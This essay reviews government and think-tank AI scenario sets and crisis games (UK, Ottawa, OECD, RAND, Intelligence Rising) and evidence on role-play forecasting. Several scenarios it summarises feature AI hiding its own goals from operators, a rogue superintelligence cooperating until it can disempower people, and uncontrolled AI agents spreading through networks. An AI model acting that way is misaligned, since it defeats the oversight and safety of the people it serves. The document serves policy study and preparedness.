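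In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data are lacking, and a fall in AI share prices holds back the economy for a while. AI writes nearly all code but still needs people for open-ended work. In Open Frontier, AI is of the same quality, but progress slows because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Firms turn to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and hostile states also benefit, and operators occasionally lose control of a system.

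In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, the economy booms and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms automate whole jobs, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new work. Much of the profit leaves the UK. In Take-Off, the most extreme of the five scenarios, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, the United States and China race each other, and the leading system hides goals of its own from the people who run it.

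The set's best feature is that two of its three capability levels each appear in two scenarios, so a reader can hold the technology constant and see how much depends on other factors. With equally capable AI, employment is stable in one scenario and unemployment reaches recession levels in another.

Take-Off has no such counterpart. Capability is at its maximum while security and cooperation are at their minimum, so if a policy fails there, a department can't easily tell whether the cause was powerful AI, uncontrolled AI or the race between states. The 2023 set separated the first two, because its two most advanced scenarios both scored 5 for capability, but one scored 4 for safety and the other 1. The office merged those scenarios on the grounds that they overlapped. The new set is tidier, but it no longer has a scenario in which extremely capable AI is also fairly safe.

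### Why the first set had no good future

The 2023 team deliberately left out largely benign futures. Its scenarios assumed no new UK policy, and most of the experts it consulted thought AI would not go well without intervention. The highest score for global cooperation in any scenario was 3.

There is a case for using only troubled futures, because they expose policies that work only when nothing goes wrong. But without an easy future, a team can miss restrictions that may prove unnecessary. Suppose a ministry is considering a costly restriction on AI. The restriction may look sensible in each of five troubled futures, and the ministry would need a future in which AI turned out to be safe to see what it might be giving up. A reader could also conclude that the scenarios showed a need for government action, when the team had assumed that need before it started.

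The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This was an improvement, but the only fairly happy future in the set seems to depend on the kind of British policy that the set is meant to exclude. In Augmented Growth, AI is mostly secure because allies, including the Five Eyes (an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), have agreed on international safety standards. The British government would presumably have had to sign up to them.

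Even there, cooperation is modest. A score of 5 means that countries agree on shared standards but still compete and build military AI. Some comply only in part, and suspicion is growing that others are cheating. Elsewhere in the document, the office lists universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock, something officials don't expect but might want to think about.

### The Ottawa workshop

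For the workshop in Ottawa, Cass-Beggs and da Mota used fewer uncertainties and gave them more values. AI capability could stall, plateau at a somewhat higher level, continue to grow fast, accelerate to AGI, or grow exponentially to superintelligence by 2030. People might or might not be able to control AI systems reliably. The frontier could have one, two, or many leading companies or states. This gives 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3).

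The British team discarded futures that seemed internally inconsistent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mostly discarded futures that they thought less useful for security officials to discuss, and they published their reasons, so anyone can trace how they reduced the number of futures.

They treated the plateau and fast growth as one case, because people living through a plateau couldn't be confident that it would last. This reduces the 30 combinations to 24. They skipped AGI because they expect it to lead to superintelligence almost at once, which leaves 18. For AI below that level they kept only the controllable versions. Weaker systems seem easier to control, and people adopt controllable systems faster, which creates more openings for misuse. That leaves 12. Finally, they merged most of the cases that differed only in the number of leading actors, and arrived at five scenarios:

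- **AI Stall.** AI hardly improves, but it becomes more reliable and spreads everywhere. Attackers make better use of it than defenders in both cybercrime and biological terrorism.
- **Precarious Precipice.** AI can do work that takes an expert hours or days, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts it too fast may come to depend on systems that fail.
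- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence. One version has five rival companies, and another has the American and Chinese governments facing each other.
- **Hyperpower.** A single company or government controls the only superintelligence, and could use it to keep power permanently.
- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody controls the superintelligence (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It cooperates with people for as long as it needs them, then destroys or disempowers them.

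Superintelligence appears in only six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. This was a reasonable choice for an audience of security officials.

Two of the selection rules are harder to accept because they settle questions on which well-informed people disagree. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip AGI because, they argue, anyone with one AI system as good as a human expert can immediately run many copies of it at high speed, and the copies will soon build something much better. In the two middle British scenarios, AI does a large share of AI research, but progress doesn't explode because computing power and good data remain scarce. If the British team is right, the world could spend years at roughly the level that the Ottawa set leaves out, and governments might still have time to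 agree on limits.

The other questionable rule is that AI below AGI stays mostly under control. In the British team's Open Frontier, operators lose control of systems at the lowest of the team's capability levels. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves cite evidence of deception and scheming in existing AI systems. Precarious Precipice mentions the risk, but no scenario in the set makes it the main problem.

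The workshop also showed how much naming a country can affect a discussion. An American and a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence are the same combination on the grid. Participants discussing the American version debated its possible benefits as well as its dangers, and named nuclear war as the main risk, perhaps because a rival might strike before the American lead grew too large. Those discussing the Chinese version identified no benefits, and some called it the worst possible outcome. A group in Beijing would presumably have had the opposite reaction.

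### The OECD's four paths

Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD asked only how capable AI will be in 2030. They didn't combine several uncertainties, so they had no grid of combinations to narrow down. They described the four paths with nine indicators, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation. A score of 5 means roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

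If progress stalls, the scores stay where they are. If progress slows, language rises to 4, and social interaction and problem solving reach 3, but robots remain at 2. The main scenarios assume that abilities keep advancing at their present speeds relative to one another. Because this may be wrong, the team added variants, including one in which AI becomes good at mathematics and coding but little else, and another in which it works well on a computer but badly in the physical world.

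The paper also extrapolates METR's measure of task length, counted in the time a human expert would need. For software, the figure was about two hours in 2025 and had been doubling every seven months. In "Progress Stalls" it doubles once more, to four hours, and stops. In "Progress Slows" each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. If one doubling takes seven months, the next four take about 9, 12, 15 and 20. That allows between four and five doublings by mid-2030, which would raise the figure from two hours to about 50, or the two days that the OECD gives. If each doubling took seven months, the figure would double eight times and reach about 500 hours.

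The estimates also show that AI may be much better at some tasks than others. In the same slow future, AI in 2030 can manage mathematical problems that would take an expert 17 days, but only an hour's worth of work on real websites.

Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against the slower paths. Progress could stall because larger models bring smaller gains, or because training AI to reason step by step helps with little besides mathematics and code. But they think some useful new algorithms are likely within five years, and that even disappointing returns would bring some improvement. As a precedent for a stall, they cite passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The comparison is helpful, but engineers understood the sound barrier, whereas nobody has identified an equivalent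 limit for AI.

The sets differ so much in design that their scenarios are not interchangeable, even where the names are similar.

| Set | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 (GO-Science) | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | No new UK policy; a few companies stay near the frontier | Largely benign futures |
| UK, 2026 (Government Office for Science) | The same five, with job losses as a sixth | No new UK policy | Very capable AI that is safe, or that few people use |
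| Ottawa (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | Capability, controllability, number of leading actors | Most other factors, including politics and the wider economy | AGI that lasts; weaker AI that is mainly out of control |
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | Pace of progress in capability | Relative progress of different abilities, except in the variants | Who controls AI and how states respond |

The Ottawa scenarios are of little use to a finance ministry worried about unemployment, and the OECD scenarios don't include a monopoly on superintelligence, which a defence ministry might want to consider. Readers interested in relations between states need the British and Canadian work, because the OECD paper treats geopolitics only as something that could speed up or slow down AI.

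### How quickly the sets have aged

In 2023, the low end of the British team's range for AI capability in 2030 was AI that did little more than answer requests. By June 2026, the low end had risen to AI that writes nearly all code, plans and delegates work among several systems, and deals with people on a user's behalf. Capability scores from the two sets of scenarios therefore aren't directly comparable. The "Wild West" scenario scored 3 and its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1, but the newer scale starts with much more capable AI.

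The OECD's lower bound became outdated even faster. Hobbs and colleagues published the paper on 3 February 2026, about four months after their evidence ended. In February, METR's figure for software tasks was already 12 hours, three times the four hours that the lower-bound scenario, "Progress Stalls", allows for 2030. According to the OECD, the paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, so its estimates have reached readers who may never see the cut-off date.

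The gap is clearer in mathematics. In "Progress Stalls", AI can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems. At the lowest British level, AI supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

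AI has passed the British floor in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A defender of the floor could point to the words "by itself" and to cases such as the Navier–Stokes result, where mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method. AI's role is clearer in a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog in November 2026 that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted the algorithm. The three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

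It has not necessarily done so elsewhere. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, and solving a famous problem doesn't show that a system can run a hospital department or repair a boiler. The lowest British level also includes AI that can't learn continuously once it is in use and robots that need controlled surroundings, and progress in mathematics doesn't refute either of those. The OECD's variant in which AI excels only at a few subjects fits the events of 2026 better than its main stalled scenario does, though even in that variant AI can't link tasks to pursue a larger goal over a longer period.

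Once events have passed a lower bound, it is no longer a useful limit on what to expect. A ministry that tests a policy against AI that can't contribute an original idea to mathematics is testing it against less capable AI than already exists. If AI reached in 2026 what a team had considered the least it might do by 2030, the team probably underestimated the pace in its other scenarios too. For example, Take-Off, the most extreme British scenario, begins in 2029, while AI 2027's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

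Estimates that are too low also tend to be exposed sooner than estimates that are too high. AI can rise above a floor for 2030 at any time, but nobody can show before 2030 that a ceiling for that year was too high. Readers should therefore allow for early news making a set look too cautious before they raise every estimate.

A scenario that sets a floor on AI progress can still be useful as a thought experiment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their own stalled scenario "highly unrealistic" but keep it to show what the spread of existing AI would do on its own. One workshop participant remarked that adoption alone would transform national security. The effect of adoption alone is as good a question in December 2026 as it was in March 2025, provided that the stall begins with the systems of December 2026. The Ottawa set has already moved its starting point forward, though somewhat inconsistently,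 since the table of combinations compares a stalled 2030 with 2025 and the story compares it with 2026.

When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed highly capable AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, according to the Government Office for Science. This makes sense for a department mainly concerned with how hospitals will use AI. But it removes Open Frontier, the only scenario in which cheap open-weight models are widespread and attackers have the advantage, and a health service has good reason to worry about cyberattacks. Highly capable AI can also be openly available, so the department could have kept the threat from attackers and assumed they had more capable AI.

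Frequent updating is another answer. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) is a "living outlook" that covers the next 36 months with three projections of AI progress. AI tools look for relevant news, and human experts review the results. Even so, the version of 6 August 2026 came out a month before the Navier–Stokes proof. And if the scenarios change every few months, a government department can no longer compare this year's test of a policy with last year's, and officials from different ministries may prepare for different futures. Fixed scenarios with a dated floor would avoid much of this. The team would keep the stories and the uncertainties, state which systems the lowest level starts from, and revise only the outdated indicators, such as those for mathematics, while leaving those for robotics unchanged.

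## Crisis games in which officials act out an AI emergency

A crisis game, also called a tabletop exercise, is one way for a ministry to learn how its own people would behave in one of its scenarios, which the scenarios alone don't show. Participants play decision-makers who must decide how to respond to an invented emergency. Since 2020, researchers have run such games about AI with students, company staff, civil servants and, in July 2026, members of the US Congress.

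### What a game adds to a written scenario

Players in a crisis game must make decisions with incomplete information, little time, and colleagues who object to their proposals, whereas someone reading a scenario can take their time and never has to commit to anything. If other players act as a rival, the rival can also respond in ways that a scenario's author did not think of.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1961 that straightforward analysis cannot map every route a conflict might take, but that people acting it out produce the complications themselves. Green (2002) cites him in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* and describes the case of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. The government was splitting up its own generating business, and Contact wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies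 in a series of trading simulations. The results contradicted the executives' beliefs about the market, so the executives ignored them. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

Taking a role also changes how people read evidence. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that Green describes, participants received identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Half had learned beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and the other half the defendant. Each group interpreted the material in its own side's favor, and their estimates diverged. An official playing the Chinese government may likewise see a threat in an American policy that looked purely defensive from the US government's position.

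### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND, where Herman Kahn developed scenarios about nuclear war, has run the largest published series of AI crisis games. The series uses a format called "The Day After", which RAND first applied to the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version about attacks on information systems during a conflict between Iran and the United States and its allies. RAND ran that version six times between January and June 1995, and the designers refined it after each run.

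*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version of the game, which takes two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned posts but needn't imitate anyone who has held them.

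In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should try to achieve, and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they do the same. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first recommendations given what they now know. Some groups finish with backcasting, in which they work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

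The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume the rest of the world is much as it is today, so they can't rely on laws, agencies or technical defences that don't exist yet.

Note-takers record the questions that the group's decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wished someone had already written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. They work this way because they think AGI is too uncertain for Washington to deal with it mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they use the games to find gaps that can be filled before a real crisis exposes them.

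Because the game is short, RAND can repeat it with many different groups. Rich Girven of RAND says the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by autumn 2025. Those runs took more than 1,400 player hours, with an average of 13 to 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven says their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

These American games have a large limitation for studying relations between states, which is that all the players belong to the same government. Nobody plays China, and the designers write the second turn in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the players recommend in the first. The games can show where American officials would disagree, but not how Beijing would react to the result.

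### Two Moonshots: race or reach an understanding

The first scenario RAND reported on was about competition with China. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs of it. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

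Players disagreed about what to do because they feared different things. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China that would make people safer in the long run.

Both camps heard the same briefing. Much of their disagreement was about whether AGI brings a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Players who thought it did were more willing to accept measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also thought there was less time, and their proposals would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

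The belief that the first to reach AGI wins is uncertain, and, worryingly, it leads people to drop the procedures that might have tested it. The players seem to have recognised part of the problem, because they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would give its owner a durable advantage, and to check technical claims such as China's 12-month schedule and the company's announcement. Their advice also depended on how they defined AGI, since the definition determined how much time there seemed to be.

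A government cannot learn from the game which camp was right. The designers also shaped much of the choice through the opening they wrote. Starting with a huge Chinese programme encourages players to think about a race, whereas a serious accident in an American laboratory might have led to a different argument.

### Robot Insurgency: an attacker nobody can name

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the game, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players don't learn until the second turn, set a week later, that the attackers are AI agents. Nobody controls these agents, and they don't communicate. They have spread through computer systems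 worldwide and begun to take over factories.

In the first turn, the players' response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. It would be hard for a government to mobilise against China while also seeking its close cooperation.

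Players unsurprisingly asked for better ways to trace an attack, since the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. The more informative result is that the responses were incompatible. If players guessed wrong about the attacker, mobilising near Taiwan could destroy the chance of cooperation just before it became essential. In the second turn, players in all four runs said that working with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that having a private channel to Beijing already in place would help.

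Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures worth taking whoever was to blame. These included strengthening cyberdefences for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Stronger defences fit the description well, but isolating data centres during a false alarm could be very expensive, and the players asked for estimates of the economic damage their emergency measures would do.

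In every run, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were in use, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran them, some of which were abroad. They also wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In the two runs where players discussed public messaging, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

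Players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks as well. All four groups had recommended large-scale coordination with companies and allies, which might have been impossible over ordinary networks. This is a good reason to repeat a game, since a ministry that had run it only once would most likely have missed the problem.

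### Who was in the room

RAND's reports can give the impression that senior officials were rehearsing their own jobs. The list of players in Robot Insurgency is more mixed.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
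| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts. The third run had one current or former government employee and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

Smith and colleagues say which concerns came up in all four runs, so the group made up entirely of current and former officials shared them. These concerns include the dependence on knowing who the attacker is, doubts about shutting down machines, and the wish to cooperate with China against a rogue AI. Where a point came up in one or two runs, readers can't tell whether officials or junior analysts raised it. The report also doesn't give the number of groups that settled on each course of action, although counting them would have been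 easy.

RAND's choice of players may also have affected the results. It looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom its own experts recommended. People who think AI is overrated were presumably less likely to be invited or to accept. Philanthropic donors helped pay for the research, and some of them have long supported work on the dangers of AI, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

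### Viral Uplift: a pandemic made with AI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's third published series, which was larger than the earlier ones. It comprised ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a global pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

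The players' advice again depended on a few disputed judgements. One was whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally. Another was whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Players also debated what would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This was sensible, partly because it doesn't require the two sides to settle their argument about AI. A system that detects an unfamiliar virus early is useful whether the virus came from an AI-assisted laboratory or from an animal. It does much less to stop several states from building such weapons, which was the other half of the scenario.

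Girven has also mentioned a scenario called Cyber Surprise and promised a report on it. RAND intends to eventually compare results across its scenarios. If the same gap appeared in a pandemic, a cyberattack and a race with China, the case for filling it would be much stronger than if it appeared in only one.

### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 officials, for a total of at least 45, compared with 17 current and former officials in Robot Insurgency.

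The players acted as cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The cabinet also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT independently and had to depend on the company's possibly biased account of the model's risks.

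In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safety measures appeared. The government could pressure a company it had funded, but that didn't help it control a model that anyone could download. The British scenario Open Frontier includes the same problem, but players in the game had to face it just after working out how to deal with FlowGPT.

Players in the sessions also lost time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed criteria for when a series of AI incidents becomes a national crisis. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. A government can address both gaps without knowing how fast AI will advance.

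Players also disagreed about whether to share some information about the threat with a small circle of trusted allies or with a much wider group that included potential adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiation during the crisis was too slow.

China was central to the American discussions, while the Europeans spent much of their time on a company their own state had promoted. This probably reflects, at least partly, real differences between the two groups' positions. But the designers put a Chinese programme in the American scenario and a national champion in the European one, so the games can't show how much of the contrast comes from those positions. Giving both groups the same scenario would be a simple way to find out.

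### Adding someone to play China

Some other exercises include a Chinese side. On 8 April 2025, Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang held one at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and of an AGI in China. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented China. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such case, which is a reason for caution when a game produces a long list of plans to commission.

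On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a crisis game in which an AI agent played China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that members of two US House of Representatives committees, from both parties, played the US government in a crisis set in summer 2027. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

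An AI opponent is cheap to run repeatedly and, unlike a human colleague, doesn't pick up the American players' assumptions by working alongside them. But it has learned about China's past conduct in cyberspace from China's own writings and from operations that became known, so it may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose a race to superintelligence or were offered a deal.

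### Intelligence Rising: rivals who can cheat

The most extensive record of AI games with competing sides comes from Intelligence Rising, which began as an informal role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of its games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in all, or between four and five hours each on average, and covered years of imagined history.

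Four teams usually play, two as states and two as technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. The teams decide at the same time and can keep their actions secret. A facilitator works out the consequences using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a roll of the dice helps determine whether it is safe.

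The facilitators saw several patterns recur:

- **Races.** Companies competed to advance as fast as possible. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally.
- **National blocs.** American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- **Theft.** Espionage was widespread, and one of the most common events was the theft of a rival's model or research secrets.
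- **Late agreements.** States often began to negotiate only near the end, under time pressure, and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both.
- **Broken agreements.** Players who had signed an agreement often defected. In one typical move, a company signs a treaty to halt advanced research until the safety work is done, and then carries on in secret.

Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. They were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time, and agreed on strict ways to check one another's compliance. Strong early action by a government did not guarantee a good outcome, because in some games the government later shifted its attention to other goals.

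These results fill a gap in RAND's, because participants in Intelligence Rising could reject an agreement or cheat on it, and often did. In Two Moonshots, players could recommend an understanding with China, but no one in the room could reject it or cheat.

### How much of this the rules produced

Some of the patterns result from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Governments in most games then failed to keep up. The players could have acted earlier, so this result is evidence about how they make decisions, but it is weak evidence that real governments will be slow.

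The dice have a similar effect. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that three are all safe is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The rules therefore make a race with several winners more dangerous than one with a single winner. This may well be true of the world, but it is an assumption made by the designers rather than a finding from the games.

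Broken agreements are harder to explain away because no rule forced anyone to cheat, but the game did make cheating attractive. Teams had individual goals and could act in secret, and everyone knew that the session would soon end. A player who breaks a promise in the last ten minutes has no future dealings to worry about, whereas governments normally expect to meet again and so have a reason to keep their word. The comparison would hold better if leaders came to believe that the first superintelligence would settle everything, since they too might then feel that future dealings no longer mattered.

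The lessons also come from the memories of only three facilitators. All three helped create the game and are among the paper's four authors, and they had exchanged experiences for years, so their agreement isn't independent. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game describing what happened, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The fourth author, who had not run any of the games, took the sensible precaution of having them write down their answers separately before comparing them, but this could not recover details that nobody had recorded.

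Hardly any of the players seem to have been serving government officials. The groups that booked games included think tanks, AI companies, insurers, students and training courses. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked on AI development or governance, or were training to. Of the in-person games, 21 were in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China.

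People in Britain or America with an interest in AI risk usually played the Chinese leaders. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. If that is difficult, most groups probably cannot portray the Politburo convincingly. The observation that China was generally "more consistent and rational" about reducing risk should therefore be read as a description of how these players imagined China.

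Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. It doesn't need to be an accurate model for that purpose. A player who signs a treaty and is then cheated learns why verification matters, even if the game's rules partly caused the cheating.

### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

RAND says its games are not predictions, but readers may still wonder whether a real cabinet would want to mobilise against China, as the players did. Green tested how well role-play predicts decisions in real conflicts, using six whose outcomes were already known and which participants were unlikely to recognise. They included a dispute between American football players and team owners, an investment decision at British Steel, and a nurses' strike.

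Green compared three methods of forecasting the outcome of a conflict. Some people, mostly students, read a description of the conflict and chose the most likely outcome from a list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same. Other participants, also mostly students, took roles and acted out the conflict in a group, usually for half an hour to an hour. Their group's decision counted as the forecast. If time ran out, they recorded what they thought the group would have decided.

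Role-play matched the real decision an average of 64 per cent of the time across the six conflicts. Game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, and people using unaided judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) gives the figures for each conflict.

| Conflict | Unaided judgement, % correct | Role-play, % correct |
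|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 5 | 29 |
| Manufacturer's plan for a new distribution arrangement | 5 | 75 |
| Football players' demand for 55% of revenue | 27 | 60 |
| British Steel investment (disguised as "Zenith") | 29 | 59 |
| Drug company's decision about a harmful product | 34 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 68 | 82 |

Role-play did better every time, but in the case of the artists' protest, seven in ten groups acted out an ending that did not happen. Anyone who had watched only one run would probably have formed a vivid but mistaken idea of what to expect.

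Role-play used more people: 933 participants produced 158 forecasts, about six people per forecast, while 290 people produced 207 forecasts by judgement. But adding more judges would not have helped much, because if only 5 per cent of people pick the right answer, a majority vote among them will almost always be wrong.

Reviewers also objected that Green had too few participants, that researchers who expected role-play to win might have influenced the results, and that groups had different amounts of time. Armstrong replied that a handful of experts is enough when they are predicting other people's behaviour, that the game theorists had the stronger motive to do well, and that varying the conditions helps to show whether they matter. He accepted that more conflicts would help, and suggested that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the study. Armstrong was not neutral, since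 four of the six conflicts came from his earlier research and he had helped to get Green's paper accepted. But repeating the study with more conflicts is a good idea, because the important sample is the six conflicts, however many people took part in each.

Many game theorists had declined to take part. Most said they were too busy, but some said that their methods didn't suit these conflicts or that the descriptions gave too little information. Green replied to his commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that role-play should still be preferred. To address the complaint about the choice of conflicts, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three of the types that game theorists preferred. Across eight conflicts, role-play was right 62 per cent of the time, game theorists 31 per cent and unaided judgement 32 per cent. Role-play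 kept its advantage in this fairer test, although the same researcher ran it.

A quicker method did moderately well. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that people who systematically listed similar past conflicts and based their forecasts on them were right 45 per cent of the time. A government without time for a game could try this, although good precedents for a rogue AI will be scarce.

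### What Green's results mean for AI games

Green's role-players were mostly students, and his thesis found that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. If that holds for AI crises, the shortage of officials in Robot Insurgency matters less for predicting what a government would decide. It is still a problem for the findings about capabilities, because only someone who has worked in the relevant agency is likely to know whether it can shut down a power station's control system, or who has the authority to order it.

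The structure of the games may matter more than who plays them. Armstrong excluded the drug company case from one calculation because all its players belonged to the same board and nobody represented the consumers. In the other five conflicts, where opposing sides met, role-play was right 61 per cent of the time and game theorists 28 per cent. In the drug company case, game theorists did better than role-players, but role-play still beat unaided judgement by 76 per cent to 34. RAND's format resembles that case because all the players are on the same side. A one-sided game may therefore have some predictive value, but the evidence for this is a single conflict. Green's main evidence supports games with a team for each side, like Intelligence Rising.

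A pay dispute is very different from an emergency involving a rogue AI. The real people in Green's conflicts knew what a strike was and what a contract would cost. Players in an AI game have to rely on guesses about what the technology can do, many of them made by the game's designers. Green also gave his participants a complete list of possible decisions, which nobody can supply for an AI emergency. At best, his results suggest that games can help predict how people would respond to a particular crisis. They give no reason to think that a game can show how likely the crisis is.

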